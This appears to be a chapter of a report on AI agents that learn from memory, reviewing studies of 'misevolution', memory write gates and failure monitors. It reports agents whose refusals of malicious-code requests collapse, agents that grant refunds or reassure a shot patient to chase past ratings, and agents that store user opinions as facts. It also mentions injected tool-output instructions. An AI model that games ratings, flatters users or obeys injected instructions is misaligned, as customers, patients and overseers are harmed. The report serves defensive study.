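In the calendar trials, the lesson was right when the agent learned it, but a lesson can also be wrong from the start and still earn good ratings. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave the name "misevolution" to self-improvement that leads to unintended and sometimes harmful behaviour. They looked for it in the agent's model weights, its memory, the tools it builds, and its workflow (how it arranges the steps that produce an answer).

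Agents can become less safe as they learn from their own experience. Models that trained themselves on coding problems they had invented became less safe on standard tests, although the problems contained nothing harmful. Eight models built tools during a harmless task and then reused them in a sensitive one, where they acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. In another experiment, a program searched for the workflow that scored best on coding tasks. The winning workflow generated three answers and picked one, but it tended to pick the most detailed answer even when that was the most harmful. The refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

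The first memory experiment used SE-Agent, which draws strategies from its past programming work. After three rounds of learning on 50 programming problems, its score on a set of such problems rose from 46% to 60%. The researchers also tested it with requests for malicious code. It refused 99.4% of them before learning and 54.4% afterwards. The share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, which anyone tracking only the programming score would have missed.

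The lessons themselves may not have been responsible. The prompt after learning also included an instruction to use strategies from earlier successes, and the experiment had no control that kept this instruction but replaced the memories with irrelevant text. This may not matter much to a company, because its agent would have both the memories and the instruction.

The second experiment involved agents that learn to please whoever scores them. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent a history of actions and ratings, followed by a new request. In one case, refunds had nearly always earned high ratings, and when a customer asked about the exchange policy, the agent issued a refund. In another, a patient had been shot, and Gemini-2.5-Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing because advice to go to hospital had rated badly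 in the past. Without the history, none of the seven models acted unsafely in any case. With it, in the one run that human judges also checked, unsafe responses ranged from 14 out of 40 for GPT-5 to 39 for Gemini-2.5-Pro.

The researchers designed these histories to reward the wrong action, so the rates measure how readily a model follows a bad record, not how often bad records arise. A longer simulation comes a little closer to measuring that. A customer-service agent handled 100 simulated requests, storing the rating for each, and the researchers gave it ten test questions after every ten requests. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly got much worse. Shortly before, the agent had refunded an unreasonable request and received a high rating, and it then treated refunds as a way to get high ratings. This was a single simulation, but it suggests that one high rating for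 an unreasonable refund could be enough to cause such a decline.

The problem mostly persists in newer models. For *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on eleven models, then added a safety reminder to the prompt. The report comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, where some of the earlier researchers also work. The table gives the average percentage of unsafe responses across the eleven models.

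| Type of work | Without memory | With memory | With memory and a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48 | 81 | 54 |
| Customer service | 1 | 89 | 80 |
| Medicine | 0 | 64 | 55 |
| Finance | 1 | 32 | 24 |

The sales cases are a poor test of memory, because the models often behaved badly in them even without it. The customer-service result is much clearer. Ten of the eleven models went from almost no unsafe responses without memory to at least 90% with it. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave no unsafe response in any of the 40 cases, so memory does not always lead to unsafe behaviour. Each model faced only ten cases per type of work, so a ten-point difference for one model is a single case.

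Shao and colleagues reminded their agents to treat memories as references and make an independent decision, which helped but not enough. SE-Agent's refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9% with no loss in its programming score, and unsafe responses in the rating cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. Both results were still far worse than the agents' behaviour without memory. In the newer tests, the reminder cut GPT-5.2's unsafe sales responses from 100% to zero but left its unsafe customer-service responses at 100%. The fixes for other kinds of misevolution were also partial. For example, extra safety training raised one self-trained model's safety score only from 59.5% to 62.75%.

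Experience can occasionally make an agent more careful. Liu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, where they could rewrite their own instructions. Many of the forum's most popular posts happened to be about safety. Four models then used one agent's rewritten instructions, and hidden commands in web pages fooled all four less often than before. The improvement was substantial for some models, but for two it was only one attack out of 30.

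### When the agent saves what the user believes

A user's approval can also distort an agent's memory even when the user gives no formal rating. Language models are prone to sycophancy, or agreeing with users when they shouldn't. In an ordinary chatbot, the effect often ends with the conversation, but an agent with memory can record the user's opinion and rely on it weeks later.

The preprint *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,600 tasks, sixteen models and two agent programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. In one task, a user says that it is never right to throw things away and that people should catalogue all their belongings, which the user calls Sentimental Archiving. The researchers then erase the conversation but keep the agent's notes. In a new session, the user asks for a guide to help clients tidy a cluttered room. The agent had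 noted the method as the user's preference, and its guide told the clients to catalogue everything.

Agents saved the tested claim in 10% to 73% of runs, depending on the model and the program. In 38.8% of all runs, they recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it, for example by turning a passing opinion into a fact or a standing procedure. In 25%, they omitted that the claim came from the user. A reviewer who later reads such an entry cannot tell that it began as someone's opinion.

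A second language model judged whether the later answers sided with the claim, reasoned from it, stated it as fact or stretched it further. The failure rate, averaged over these four faults, was 68.1% when the agent had saved the claim and 35.6% when it had not. Newer models failed much less often overall, but a saved claim still more than doubled their failure rate, from 16.8% to 40.8%.

The gap probably overstates how much saving a claim leads an agent to repeat it. The agents chose what to save, and an agent that found a claim convincing in a given run was more likely both to save it and to repeat it. Comparing runs of the same task reduces the gap to 28.4 points but doesn't remove this problem. The judge also saw the agent's notes while scoring the answers, which may have made it more likely to notice a saved claim. Human labels on 50 tasks were within one point of the judge's on a five-point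 scale in 88% of cases, but this is only limited reassurance because one point can separate a pass from a failure.

Some of the failures may also not have been mistakes. For half of the tasks, the answer counted as right was the most popular comment on an online advice forum. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a related benchmark, points out that using a memory is not in itself sycophantic. If the user had asked for help with his own room, following his preference would have been reasonable.

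Mao and colleagues came closer to testing cause and effect when they told one model, MiniMax-M3, not to save such claims. In Hermes-Agent, the share of runs with a saved claim fell from 22.8% to 14.2%, and the failure rate fell from 35.3% to 29.3%. Less saving can't explain the whole 6-point drop in failures. On the study's figures, a saved claim raised this model's failure rate by about 23 points, so an 8.6-point fall in the share of runs with one should have lowered the overall failure rate by about 2 points. The remaining notes also stated the claim more cautiously, which may account for some of the rest.

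The agents' notes are good evidence that they record opinions as facts, but the evidence on how much this changes later answers is weaker. When a user changed his mind, asking the agent to correct its notes worked better than taking the claim back in conversation. On later questions in the same field, correcting the notes lowered the failure rate from 36.3% to 30.3%, while taking the claim back lowered it to 33.6%.

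### Checks for a deployed agent

A company can turn these experiments into routine checks. It should keep a sample of finished tasks whose results someone has verified. After a software update, a new form or a change of policy, it should have the agent repeat them on a test copy of the software. The agent should use its own memory bank, because an invented one may contain habits that the real agent lacks. The company should change the names, dates and amounts so that the agent can't copy an old answer, and update the expected answers to follow the new rules. Someone should then compare what the software has stored with what the task required, rather than rely on the agent's report. Afterwards, the company should discard whatever the agent wrote to memory during the test.

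This only works for changes that the company knows about. Unannounced ones need a monitor.

If a task fails, running it again on a copy of the agent with an empty memory bank helps to find the reason.

| With memory | Without memory | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeeds | A lesson is out of date or was never right |
| Fails | Fails | The task, the software or its documentation is the problem |
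| Succeeds | Fails | The memory is still useful |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The task doesn't need the memory |

The copy sometimes needs extra facts for the comparison to be fair. Xu and colleagues tested agents without memory on tasks that referred to earlier information, such as "my review panel". The agents succeeded in only 3% to 10% of these tasks because they lacked facts such as who was on the panel. The tester should put such facts in the request but leave out any advice on how to use the software. The copy may also succeed by a lucky guess, and results vary from run to run, so one comparison is not enough. A company with no test software could have the copy propose actions on live work without carrying them out, and ask a person to review cases where the two agents disagree.

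The company should never track task scores alone, because SE-Agent's score rose while its refusals collapsed. It also needs a fixed set of requests that the agent should refuse or pass to a person, and should run them at intervals on a copy of the agent with its current memory. Some should be blatant, such as a request for malicious code. Most should come from the agent's own job, such as a customer's question about the refund policy, which the agent should answer with an explanation instead of a refund. Adding a few acceptable requests will show whether the agent has started refusing everything. To test for saved opinions, the tester can state a false claim in one session, ask a neutral question in the next, and read what the agent wrote down in between.

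Ten test requests are not many. If an agent misbehaves with probability p on each, and the requests are independent, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n requests is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent misbehaves on 10% of requests, a test of 10 requests would reveal the misbehavior about 65% of the time, and a test of 30 requests would reveal it about 96% of the time.

The time between tests should depend on how many tasks the agent has done, not on the calendar. In the simulation by Shao and colleagues, the agent went from stable to unsafe within ten requests. An office agent that handles 50 requests a day and is tested once a month could apply the same bad lesson to a thousand customers before the next test. The researchers recommend testing each change to the agent before it goes live. This would be safest, but it would be expensive for an agent that rewrites its memory after every task.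 A company could instead run a short test every few dozen tasks and the full set after any known change.

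## Deciding what may enter memory

Regular tests can reveal that an agent has learned something wrong, but by then it may have applied the lesson to dozens of tasks. A company can intervene earlier, when the agent is about to save the lesson. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, finds that most systems treat writing to memory as a fixed extraction routine, and rarely as the moment to record an entry's source and authority. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that admitting unreliable experience spreads errors, but that being too strict also does harm, because rejecting useful experience removes evidence the agent needs for later learning.

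### Four write policies

The simplest policy is to store everything without screening it. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared this policy with stricter ones on three agents. One answered questions about patient records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a network. Each agent retrieved similar past tasks and its answers to them to use as examples. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

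| Write policy | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing to the starting memory | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Store everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Store what a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Store only correct answers | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Agents did worse when they stored everything than when they learned nothing, and the difference was clear for the first two agents. They tended to copy what they retrieved. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the new answer resembled the stored answer, whether or not that answer was right. The agent then saved the copy too.

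Having a model judge each answer stops some of the errors but adds a model call per task. Compared with a fixed memory, this nearly doubled the score on patient records, but the driving agent still did worse, presumably because the judge approved too many bad plans.

A judge also depends on what the memory writer shows it. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined what two personal assistants had stored. Of the stored proposals that users had never acknowledged, 86% to 100% appeared in memory as confirmed information. One assistant kept the limits on only 4% to 11% of the proposals meant for particular situations. A judge that reads only the finished entry can't detect either change, so it needs the trajectory too.

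The third policy is to test a lesson before storing it. This takes many extra agent runs. Testing keeps out lessons that fail, but it misses errors that the tests don't cover.

The last method is to ask a person. In *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for memory systems, the software shows a reviewer how a new entry would change the memory and saves it only if the reviewer approves. Deletions and merges go through the same step. A reviewer who knows the company's rules can stop a lesson that no automated test would have flagged. But reviewing entries takes time, and the reviewer may still approve a wrong lesson that sounds sensible. A reviewer who rewrites an entry can also introduce a contradiction, and *Always-On Agents* notes that direct editing usually has no check for contradictions.

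None of these works measured how many bad entries a real reviewer finds. Xiong and colleagues call their strictest policy "human evaluation", but they simulated the human by comparing each answer with the correct one. The last row of the table therefore shows what a perfect reviewer would achieve.

### Trying to refute a lesson

Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe the most detailed design for testing lessons, falsification-gated self-evolution, in the preprint *When Should Agents Remember?* In a preliminary study without a gate, they had the agent write a lesson in free text after each task. They then compared its results with and without the lesson on the original task, on similar tasks where the lesson should help, on tasks that looked similar but needed a different approach, and on tasks it had already solved.

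Many lessons helped with similar tasks but did harm on tasks that only looked similar. Broad lessons did more harm than those with explicit conditions. Errors also built up when the agent kept every lesson that had improved performance on the task it came from, so that improvement is a poor test of whether to keep a lesson. Some harmful lessons became safe and stayed useful once the researchers added a condition. The researchers call the study exploratory and don't give the sizes of these effects in the text, so the study is more useful for understanding the design than for judging how large the problem is.

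The gate works like this:

1. A language model reads the task, the trajectory and the result, and proposes up to three lessons. Each has a precondition (when it applies), a change in behaviour, an expected effect, and a verifier, which is a program that scores the outcome.
2. The system collects 8 target tasks, which meet the precondition but differ from the original task, and 16 falsification tasks, which it chooses to expose an overly broad rule. Some of these lie at the edge of the precondition or just outside it, and others are decoys that only look relevant. A further 16 regression tasks are ones the agent can already do.
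3. The agent attempts the tasks with and without the lesson, which at this stage is only in a temporary copy of its memory.
4. The system accepts, narrows or rejects the lesson.

Let Δ(x) be the score on task x with the lesson minus the score without it. The gate calculates

G = average of Δ(x) over the target tasks

F = share of falsification tasks where Δ(x) < 0 or the expected effect is missing

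D = average of max(0, −Δ(x)) over the regression tasks

and accepts the lesson if G ≥ 0.03, F ≤ 0.05 and D ≤ 0.01. One failure in 16 is already 6.25%, so a lesson must survive every falsification task.

If the lesson helps enough but also causes harm, the system looks for a narrower precondition that would separate the failures from the successes. If it finds one, it rewrites the precondition once, repeats the tests on a new selection of tasks, and rejects the lesson if it fails again. After accepting a lesson, the system keeps checking the lesson's results and stops retrieving it if it fails too often.

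In one case, the agent had learned to edit the existing calendar event whenever a request mentioned "reschedule". This rule raised the score on target tasks by 10.4 points but failed 3 of the 16 falsification tasks, because some users wanted a second event, a cancellation or only a new reminder. A narrower rule, which required exactly one matching event and an explicit request to change its time, raised the score by 7.6 points and failed none of the falsification tasks. The gate rejected outright another lesson that told the agent to follow urgent instructions in a tool's output, because it would have let an attacker control the agent.

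The next table compares the full gate with weaker versions and with ACE, an earlier method that builds up a playbook from experience. All used the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1. AppWorld is a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps. A harmful entry is an accepted entry that lowered scores on tasks the system had not used for testing.

| Method | WebArena, % passed | AppWorld, % passed | Harmful entries, % |
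|---|---|---|---|
| Full gate | 39.8 | 78.8 | 3.6 |
| A model's judgement replaces the verifier | 36.7 | 74.1 | 9.4 |
| No falsification tasks | 37.4 | 75.8 | 10.6 |
| Lessons in free text | 35.6 | 72.9 | 11.3 |
| ACE, learning as it works | 26.4 | 68.2 | 7.9 |

Writing lessons with explicit conditions mattered at least as much as trying to refute them. In one run, the gate accepted 104 of 380 candidate lessons. Another 101 helped enough on the target tasks to pass a gate that tested only for benefit, but they failed the other tests, with an average falsification rate of 22.8%.

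The gain in task scores is less certain than the drop in harmful entries. The best earlier method on WebArena, which used GPT-4o, completed 36.7% of tasks, and an agent with the gate completed 39.2% using the same model. Both are well below the 54.8% that Ye and colleagues' newer model achieved with no memory, and nobody has tested the gate on an agent that strong. Harmful-entry rates also vary by benchmark, from 1.9% on school mathematics to 13.1% on recalling long conversations. Most are above the headline 3.6%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The lowest rates are for mathematics and short programs, which software can check exactly, but little office work can be checked that way.

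Testing is also expensive. Each candidate lesson needs a test on 40 tasks, which takes 80 runs if the system has no saved results from before the lesson. Ye and colleagues paid about three cents per WebArena task. At that price, testing a lesson learned from one task would cost up to $2.50.

### Errors that the tests don't cover

A gate cannot catch an error that appears in none of its tests. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their mathematical guarantee covers only the kinds of task the tests came from. The gate also excludes tasks that the verifier cannot score, so it does not test lessons about them.

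A faulty verifier is worse, because every test shares its fault. The Haversine lesson would probably have failed this gate, since a task asking for the exact driving distance would have exposed it. But the exchange-rate lesson would have passed if the verifier checked only whether the expense form accepted the figure. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) similarly notes that when agents write programs for themselves, passing a test may show only that the program doesn't crash. Letting the agent write its own tests doesn't solve the problem either. *Self-Evolving Beyond Human-Crafted Experience for EDA Scripting* (2026) warns that such tests can be gamed, and concludes that a memory needs an outside gate based on known correct results.

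More tests help only if they make different mistakes. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, express the trade-off as a condition. Suppose a share π of proposed lessons is beneficial, with average gain G, and the rest do average harm L. If the gate accepts beneficial lessons with probability α and harmful ones with probability β, memory improves the agent on average only when

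π α G > (1 − π) β L

Two checks that each miss 20% of harmful lessons will together miss 4% if their errors are independent, but 20% if they both miss the same lessons. Adding more checks that miss those same lessons won't lower the 20%.

In their experiment, an agent repaired programs from several families, each with its own kind of fault. It learned a rule from one family, and the rule passed that family's tests. When the agent applied the rule to every task, its average score was 0.713, lower than the 0.775 of an agent that never learned. When it applied the rule only within the original family, the average was 0.816. Restricting a lesson to the situations in which it passed its tests therefore limits the damage from errors nobody tested for. However, the tasks in this experiment came labelled by family, and an office would have to work out which tasks belong together.

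Sixteen tests are also few. A lesson that fails on 10% of similar tasks has a 19% chance of passing 16 random ones. Tang and colleagues catch more bad lessons by choosing tasks likely to cause trouble. With eight tests, their method found about twice as many as random selection did. But by the formula behind their guarantee, it would take more than 150 falsification tasks with no failures to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%.

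Some agents may not need such a strict gate. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, one run put lessons through a simpler screening, then recorded the results of the final test but stored the lessons regardless. The memory stayed safe throughout the experiment. Accepted updates broke 9.5% of the tasks the agent had previously solved every time, while rerunning the agent with an unchanged memory broke 25.9%. An update can hardly be safer than no change, so the gate had probably favoured lucky runs.

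### How many lessons to keep

A company must also decide how many of the accepted lessons the agent should see. Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) address this in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, which describes a memory system that IBM has built into its own products. A model writes one to three short lessons after each task, then merges near-duplicates into guidelines and records how many lessons support each guideline.

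With DeepSeek-V3.2, 147 tasks produced 290 lessons, which became 191 guidelines. The agent passed 79.8% of 168 AppWorld tasks without memory and 89.3% with all the guidelines. The researchers had first asked the model for a small set of highly relevant rules. It wrote twelve, which "read well", but they raised the pass rate to only 82.7%, a gain less than a third as large as the full set's.

A weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, did better with fewer guidelines. It passed 39.9% of tasks without memory, 51.2% with all 199 of its guidelines and 55.4% with about 29 that the system selected for each task. Jayaram and colleagues conclude that the right amount of memory depends on the model. But each model wrote its own guidelines, so the weaker one may have had worse guidelines rather than more trouble using them. The researchers also chose the best setting on the same tasks they used to report the results,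 which slightly favours the selected subset.

These results make human review harder, because people can read twelve rules carefully but the agent needed the long list. An office agent that handles 50 requests a day and records two lessons from each would produce about 100 lessons a day. Reading them at one minute each would take more than an hour and a half.

One way to reduce the work is to use a lesson only after several tasks have supported it, as one method in *Beyond Endpoint Performance* does. In IBM's system, keeping only the 47 guidelines with at least two supporting lessons lowered the score by six tasks, from 89.3% to 85.7%. That is only one task more than the difference the researchers treat as noise.

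Repetition also doesn't make a lesson right. Many APIs return long lists one page at a time. One well-supported guideline was to keep requesting pages until one held fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the default was 5, so it stopped after the first page and failed a task it had passed without memory. The researchers corrected the guideline by hand. They say they would not run such a system unattended without some signal of whether a lesson is correct or still current.

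Random variation is also a problem for a gate. About 32 of the 168 tasks changed outcome between identical runs with DeepSeek-V3.2. If a gate scored each of its eight target tasks as pass or fail on a single run, one lucky result would look like a 12.5-point gain, four times the required minimum. Tang and colleagues average repeated runs when results vary, which adds to the cost.

### When nothing is being written

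Sometimes an agent saves nothing to memory. In CUGA, IBM's assistant, one part of the program never called the function that writes to memory, so the agent could read its memory but not add to it. No error appeared, and an evaluation on 50 tasks found no significant effect from memory. Anyone who trusted that result would have concluded that memory doesn't help. After the repair, CUGA with GLM-5.3-Flash scored 93.2% on AppWorld with memory and 87.8% without it.

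Jayaram and colleagues report other silent faults. One model rejected a setting included in every request, and the test program ignored the error, so each task failed after a single model call while the log looked plausible. Merging lessons also erased the count of lessons supporting each guideline, because the software copied only a fixed list of fields. Without that count, the software could no longer select guidelines by support. Losing an entry's sources in the same way would make the entry harder to trace.

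An agent's memory can grow without the agent learning. In *SuperLocalMemory 4.0*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) describe ten mechanisms in their own product that were built and connected but had no effect or could not be observed. One was supposed to learn which search methods returned useful memories. It recorded 5,657 trials without changing any of its 459 estimates, because two components used different identifiers and the feedback never arrived. Counting the trials would not have revealed the problem. The developers conclude that a check must not rely on the mechanism it is checking.

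From these faults, a company can put together a few health checks:

- Count the entries in the memory bank after every batch of tasks, and raise an alarm if the number doesn't grow. A gate may also have rejected everything, so log proposals and rejections as well.
- Stop and report any error within a task, and set a minimum number of model calls that a real attempt requires.
- Watch long runs for signs that they have stalled.
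- Add up the supporting lessons before and after each merge. The totals should match.
- Save a harmless test entry, give the agent a task that depends on it, and confirm that its behaviour changes. Then delete the entry.

### From a broad rule to a reviewable entry

Suppose the office agent from the earlier example again proposes its broad rule of taking the rate for foreign currency from a recent claim. The company runs the rule through a gate with Tang and colleagues' thresholds. The accounts team supplies the correct amounts, so the verifier checks each figure against the official rate for the day of the expense. The results here are invented.

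The eight target tasks are foreign-currency claims with the rate page offline. The agent abandons all eight without the lesson but gets three right with it, because a recent claim happens to have the same date, so G is 0.375. The falsification tasks include old lira claims, supplier invoices and claims for which the rate page works. The lesson fails on 7 of these 16 tasks, so F is 0.44. It also makes the agent fail 4 of the 16 tasks that it could already do, so D is 0.25.

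The lesson helps, but it does far too much harm. In every failure, the rate page was working, the older claim had a different date, or the task was an invoice. The system therefore narrows the precondition and tests the new version on fresh tasks. This time the agent gets all eight target tasks right, with no failures on the other 32. The memory bank receives this entry:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
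| Conditions of use | The task is an expense claim in a foreign currency. The official rate page does not load. A paid claim in the same currency has the same expense date and took its rate from that page. |
| Lesson | Use the rate from that claim. |
| Do not use for | Supplier invoices, or claims with a different expense date. |
| Expected effect | The amount matches the official rate for the day of the expense. |
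| Source | The agent's first Swiss franc claim, with a link to the trajectory. Narrowed from a broader rule. |
| Date | 2 March 2026 |
| Test results | 8 of 8 target tasks correct; 0 of 16 falsification tasks and 0 of 16 regression tasks failed. |
| Approved by | Accounts manager |
| Expiry | 2 June 2026, or any earlier change to the expense policy, the form or the rate page. |

The software should fill in the source and date from its own logs. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) takes a similar precaution with its entries, which record a situation, a lesson, a scope and their provenance. It labels each entry as private or shared according to the material the entry came from, rather than letting the memory writer choose the label. It also reviews the whole memory at intervals, because a writer that sees one task at a time can set an entry's conditions too narrowly or too broadly.

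The company should keep the rejected rule in a separate record that the agent cannot retrieve. *ETA* (2026), a system for agents that act in physical settings, keeps such a record of failed updates. If the agent proposes the broad rule again after another outage, the reviewer can see why it was rejected.

The expiry date covers changes that no test could have included. If the company issues payment cards in April and requires the rate on the card statement, the entry becomes wrong for card payments. Someone should withdraw it then, but if nobody remembers, the agent stops using it in June. Xu and colleagues found that agents with out-of-date experience rarely look up the new rule themselves.

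## Detecting failures the agent does not report

An expiry date limits how long an agent can use an outdated lesson. To discover the problem sooner, a company needs a monitor that reads the agent's records while the agent works and raises an alarm when it finds signs of failure. The agent seems well placed to write this monitor, since it wrote the lessons and should know what they depend on.

*Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) tested whether agents write checks that detect their own failures. The agents mostly did not, although they could usually repair the failures once someone pointed them out.

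### Checks that pass while the program fails

Each agent in this preprint learns by writing a program for a task, running it, studying where it failed and revising it. The finished program runs without calling a language model. The results therefore apply directly to agents that accumulate programs, and only by analogy to agents that keep a memory bank of written lessons.

Three of the five tasks were games. The program steers a submarine that rescues divers in Seaquest, climbs from level to level in Kangaroo, and has to survive in an open world in Craftax. The other two tasks were closer to office work. One program adds and removes servers as traffic changes (service autoscaling), and another compiles a daily report from simulated apps (AppWorld). Most of the results come from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

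The researchers told the agents to write down the assumptions each rule in the program relied on and to add a check to run at every step. A check could confirm its assumption, contradict it or be inconclusive. It raised an alarm after three contradictions, provided they outnumbered the confirmations (in AppWorld, one contradiction was enough).

Cao and colleagues then froze each program and changed its environment. An action might have a new cost, for example, or a measurement might arrive late. Separate Codex sessions wrote nearly all of the changes without seeing the programs, and the researchers kept only changes under which the task was still possible. If J₀ is a program's average score before the change and J₁ its score afterwards, the program failed when

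J₁ < ½ J₀

Two detectors outside the program, an outcome rule and a general monitor, served as comparisons for the agents' checks. The outcome rule raises an alarm when the number of successes, such as rescued divers, falls below half the program's usual average. The general monitor uses no information about the task. It learns from 20 normal runs how often things move, appear or change, and raises an alarm when a run falls outside the usual ranges.

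In the table, "missed" is the percentage of failures that raised no alarm, and "needless" is the percentage of changes that left the program working but raised an alarm. Codex wrote all the programs.

| Task | Own checks: missed | Own checks: needless | Outcome rule: missed | Outcome rule: needless | General monitor: missed | General monitor: needless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 52 | 23 | 7 | 11 | 5 | 69 |
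| Kangaroo | 55 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 18 | 58 |
| Service autoscaling | 64 | 13 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 52 |
| AppWorld | 89 | 0 | – | – | 61 | 40 |
| Craftax | 0 | 32 | 25 | 7 | 0 | 100 |

The Craftax row is based on only eight failures. The general monitor was useless in Craftax because it also went off on 68% of days when nothing had changed. The outcome rule has no figures for AppWorld because a program there cannot check whether its report is correct.

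The miss rates are less certain than they appear because a few changes caused most of the failures. In Seaquest, five changes caused 187 of the 295 failures. When the researchers pooled all the programs with checks and accounted for this concentration, only AppWorld's miss rate was clearly above one half. The AppWorld result had a different weakness, which was that the researchers chose its definition of failure after two earlier definitions produced too few failures to study. They then preregistered the new definition and repeated the test with 16 new programs, whose checks missed 95% of the failures.

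The comparison also favors the outcome rule. A program counts as failed when it loses half its score, so a rule that checks for the loss of half the successes is nearly the definition of failure and is almost certain to detect it. But the agents were free to write such a rule themselves. In a later batch of 16 Seaquest programs written under the same instructions, none checked whether rescues were still happening.

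### What the checks did not examine

One Seaquest program checked that touching a diver added one to the number of divers on board. After a change made the divers swim away, the submarine never touched one again, so the check never produced a result. Steering and oxygen worked as before, and the checks on them passed. Rescues fell from 3.6 per run to zero, but these checks raised no alarm in any of the ten runs. The general monitor raised an alarm in all ten because the number of divers on board had stopped changing.

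The check was correct but covered too little of the record, and making its alarm more sensitive would not have fixed that. Across the Seaquest programs, an alarm at the first contradiction would have missed only 11% of failures but gone off in 79% of ordinary runs. Cao and colleagues got much better results by keeping the programs as they were and adding checks on other recorded statistics. Adding statistics known to respond to the change in question cut misses from 52% to 4%, while adding the same number of unrelated statistics left them at 50%. Adding 32 statistics picked at random also cut misses to 4%, so a monitor can catch most of these failures without anyone predicting the change.

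Counting how often each check gave a verdict also helped. For the diver check, that number fell to zero, which should have raised an alarm. An alarm based on the usual number of confirmations and contradictions missed 15% of the Seaquest failures and went off in 4% of ordinary runs. The researchers chose its settings on the same data, but with those settings unchanged, it still missed just 11% to 20% of failures in other groups of Codex programs. It missed 48% in programs by six other models.

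The agents had little reason to write better checks, because the improvement process kept or discarded versions by task score alone and a program with useless checks scored as well as one with good ones. Xu and colleagues' experienced agents had similarly little reason to keep consulting the documentation, and they stopped after a few successes.

### Telling the agent what the checks are for

For another set of programs, the researchers added one paragraph to the instructions, telling the agent that the environment might change without notice, that nobody would be watching, and that only a failed check could call it back to repair its program.

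With Codex, misses fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to 0% in AppWorld. Cao and colleagues report that they had wrongly predicted, in writing, that most of the gap would remain. All 16 Seaquest programs now included a deadline, such as a maximum time between deliveries of rescued divers. Without these deadlines, the programs would have missed 70%. In AppWorld, where the program had no access to the outcome, Codex compared different ways of getting the same information. For example, it checked that a filtered list matched the one it got by filtering the full list itself. A company could ask an agent that reads office software to make similar comparisons.

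It is unclear which part of the paragraph led to the result. It included the purpose of the checks, a warning that an API might start to respond differently, and an instruction to write checks that would fail whenever the task could no longer succeed, "whatever the reason". The warning described exactly the kind of change made in the AppWorld test, so an agent with a vaguer instruction might do worse.

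Weaker models gained little or nothing. In AppWorld, Qwen3.8-27B's miss rate fell from 94% to 84%, while gemma-4-31B's rose from 86% to 100%. Mistral-Medium-3.5's rose from 51% to 87%, though the 51% was low only because half of its earlier programs raised an alarm every day.

Codex's monitors got worse when the researchers asked for wide coverage, telling it to record every kind of object and the range of every number. The monitors missed no failures but went off in 99.8% of ordinary Seaquest runs, because Codex had measured the ranges on a few runs and almost any new run fell outside at least one range.

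### Repairs and late calls

Cao and colleagues also called the agent back after every failure, whether or not there had been an alarm, without telling it what had changed. Among the failures that had raised no alarm, Codex repaired 69 of 77 in Seaquest, all 37 in service autoscaling and all 55 in AppWorld. The repairs raised the Seaquest programs' performance from 5% to 81% of its original level.

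The researchers then replayed ten-day deployments in which the environment changed before the fourth day. Without any call to the agent, the failing Seaquest programs achieved 35% of their normal ten-day total. This rose to 46% when the programs' own checks triggered the calls, 81% when the general monitor did, and 86% when the agent was called on the day of the change. With the programs' own checks, perfect repairs would have raised the total only from 46% to 47%. For an agent as capable as Codex, money is therefore better spent on detecting failures than on improving repairs.

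In service autoscaling, an earlier alarm helped Mistral-Medium-3.5 and gemma-4-31B little because they repaired few of their failures. In AppWorld, roughly a fifth of the open models' repairs produced programs that failed under the original conditions. All of the agents could also experiment freely in the changed environment, which an agent that pays real invoices usually cannot do. Restoring such an agent's program also does not reverse payments it has already made.

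### How many alarms are worth answering

Suppose a company's software changes 100 times and 20 of the changes break the agent's program. At the Seaquest rates, the program's own checks would detect about 10 of the 20 failures (48%) and raise false alarms for about 18 of the other 80 changes (23%).

| Detector | Genuine alarms | Failures missed | Needless alarms | Genuine share of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
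| Own checks | 9.6 | 10.4 | 18.4 | 34% |
| Outcome rule | 18.6 | 1.4 | 8.8 | 68% |
| General monitor | 19.0 | 1.0 | 55.2 | 26% |

The outcome rule is the best choice when the outcome is visible. The general monitor finds 0.4 more failures than the outcome rule but raises about 46 more needless alarms. The agent's own checks find fewer failures than the outcome rule and raise more needless alarms.

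If p is the share of changes that break the program, m the miss rate and f the rate of needless alarms, the genuine share is

p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

The result depends heavily on p. If only 5 of the 100 changes break the program, the share of alarms that are genuine falls to 31% for the outcome rule, 10% for the agent's checks and 7% for the general monitor. At 7%, about thirteen of every fourteen alarms are false, and a person who keeps finding nothing wrong will probably stop investigating them carefully.

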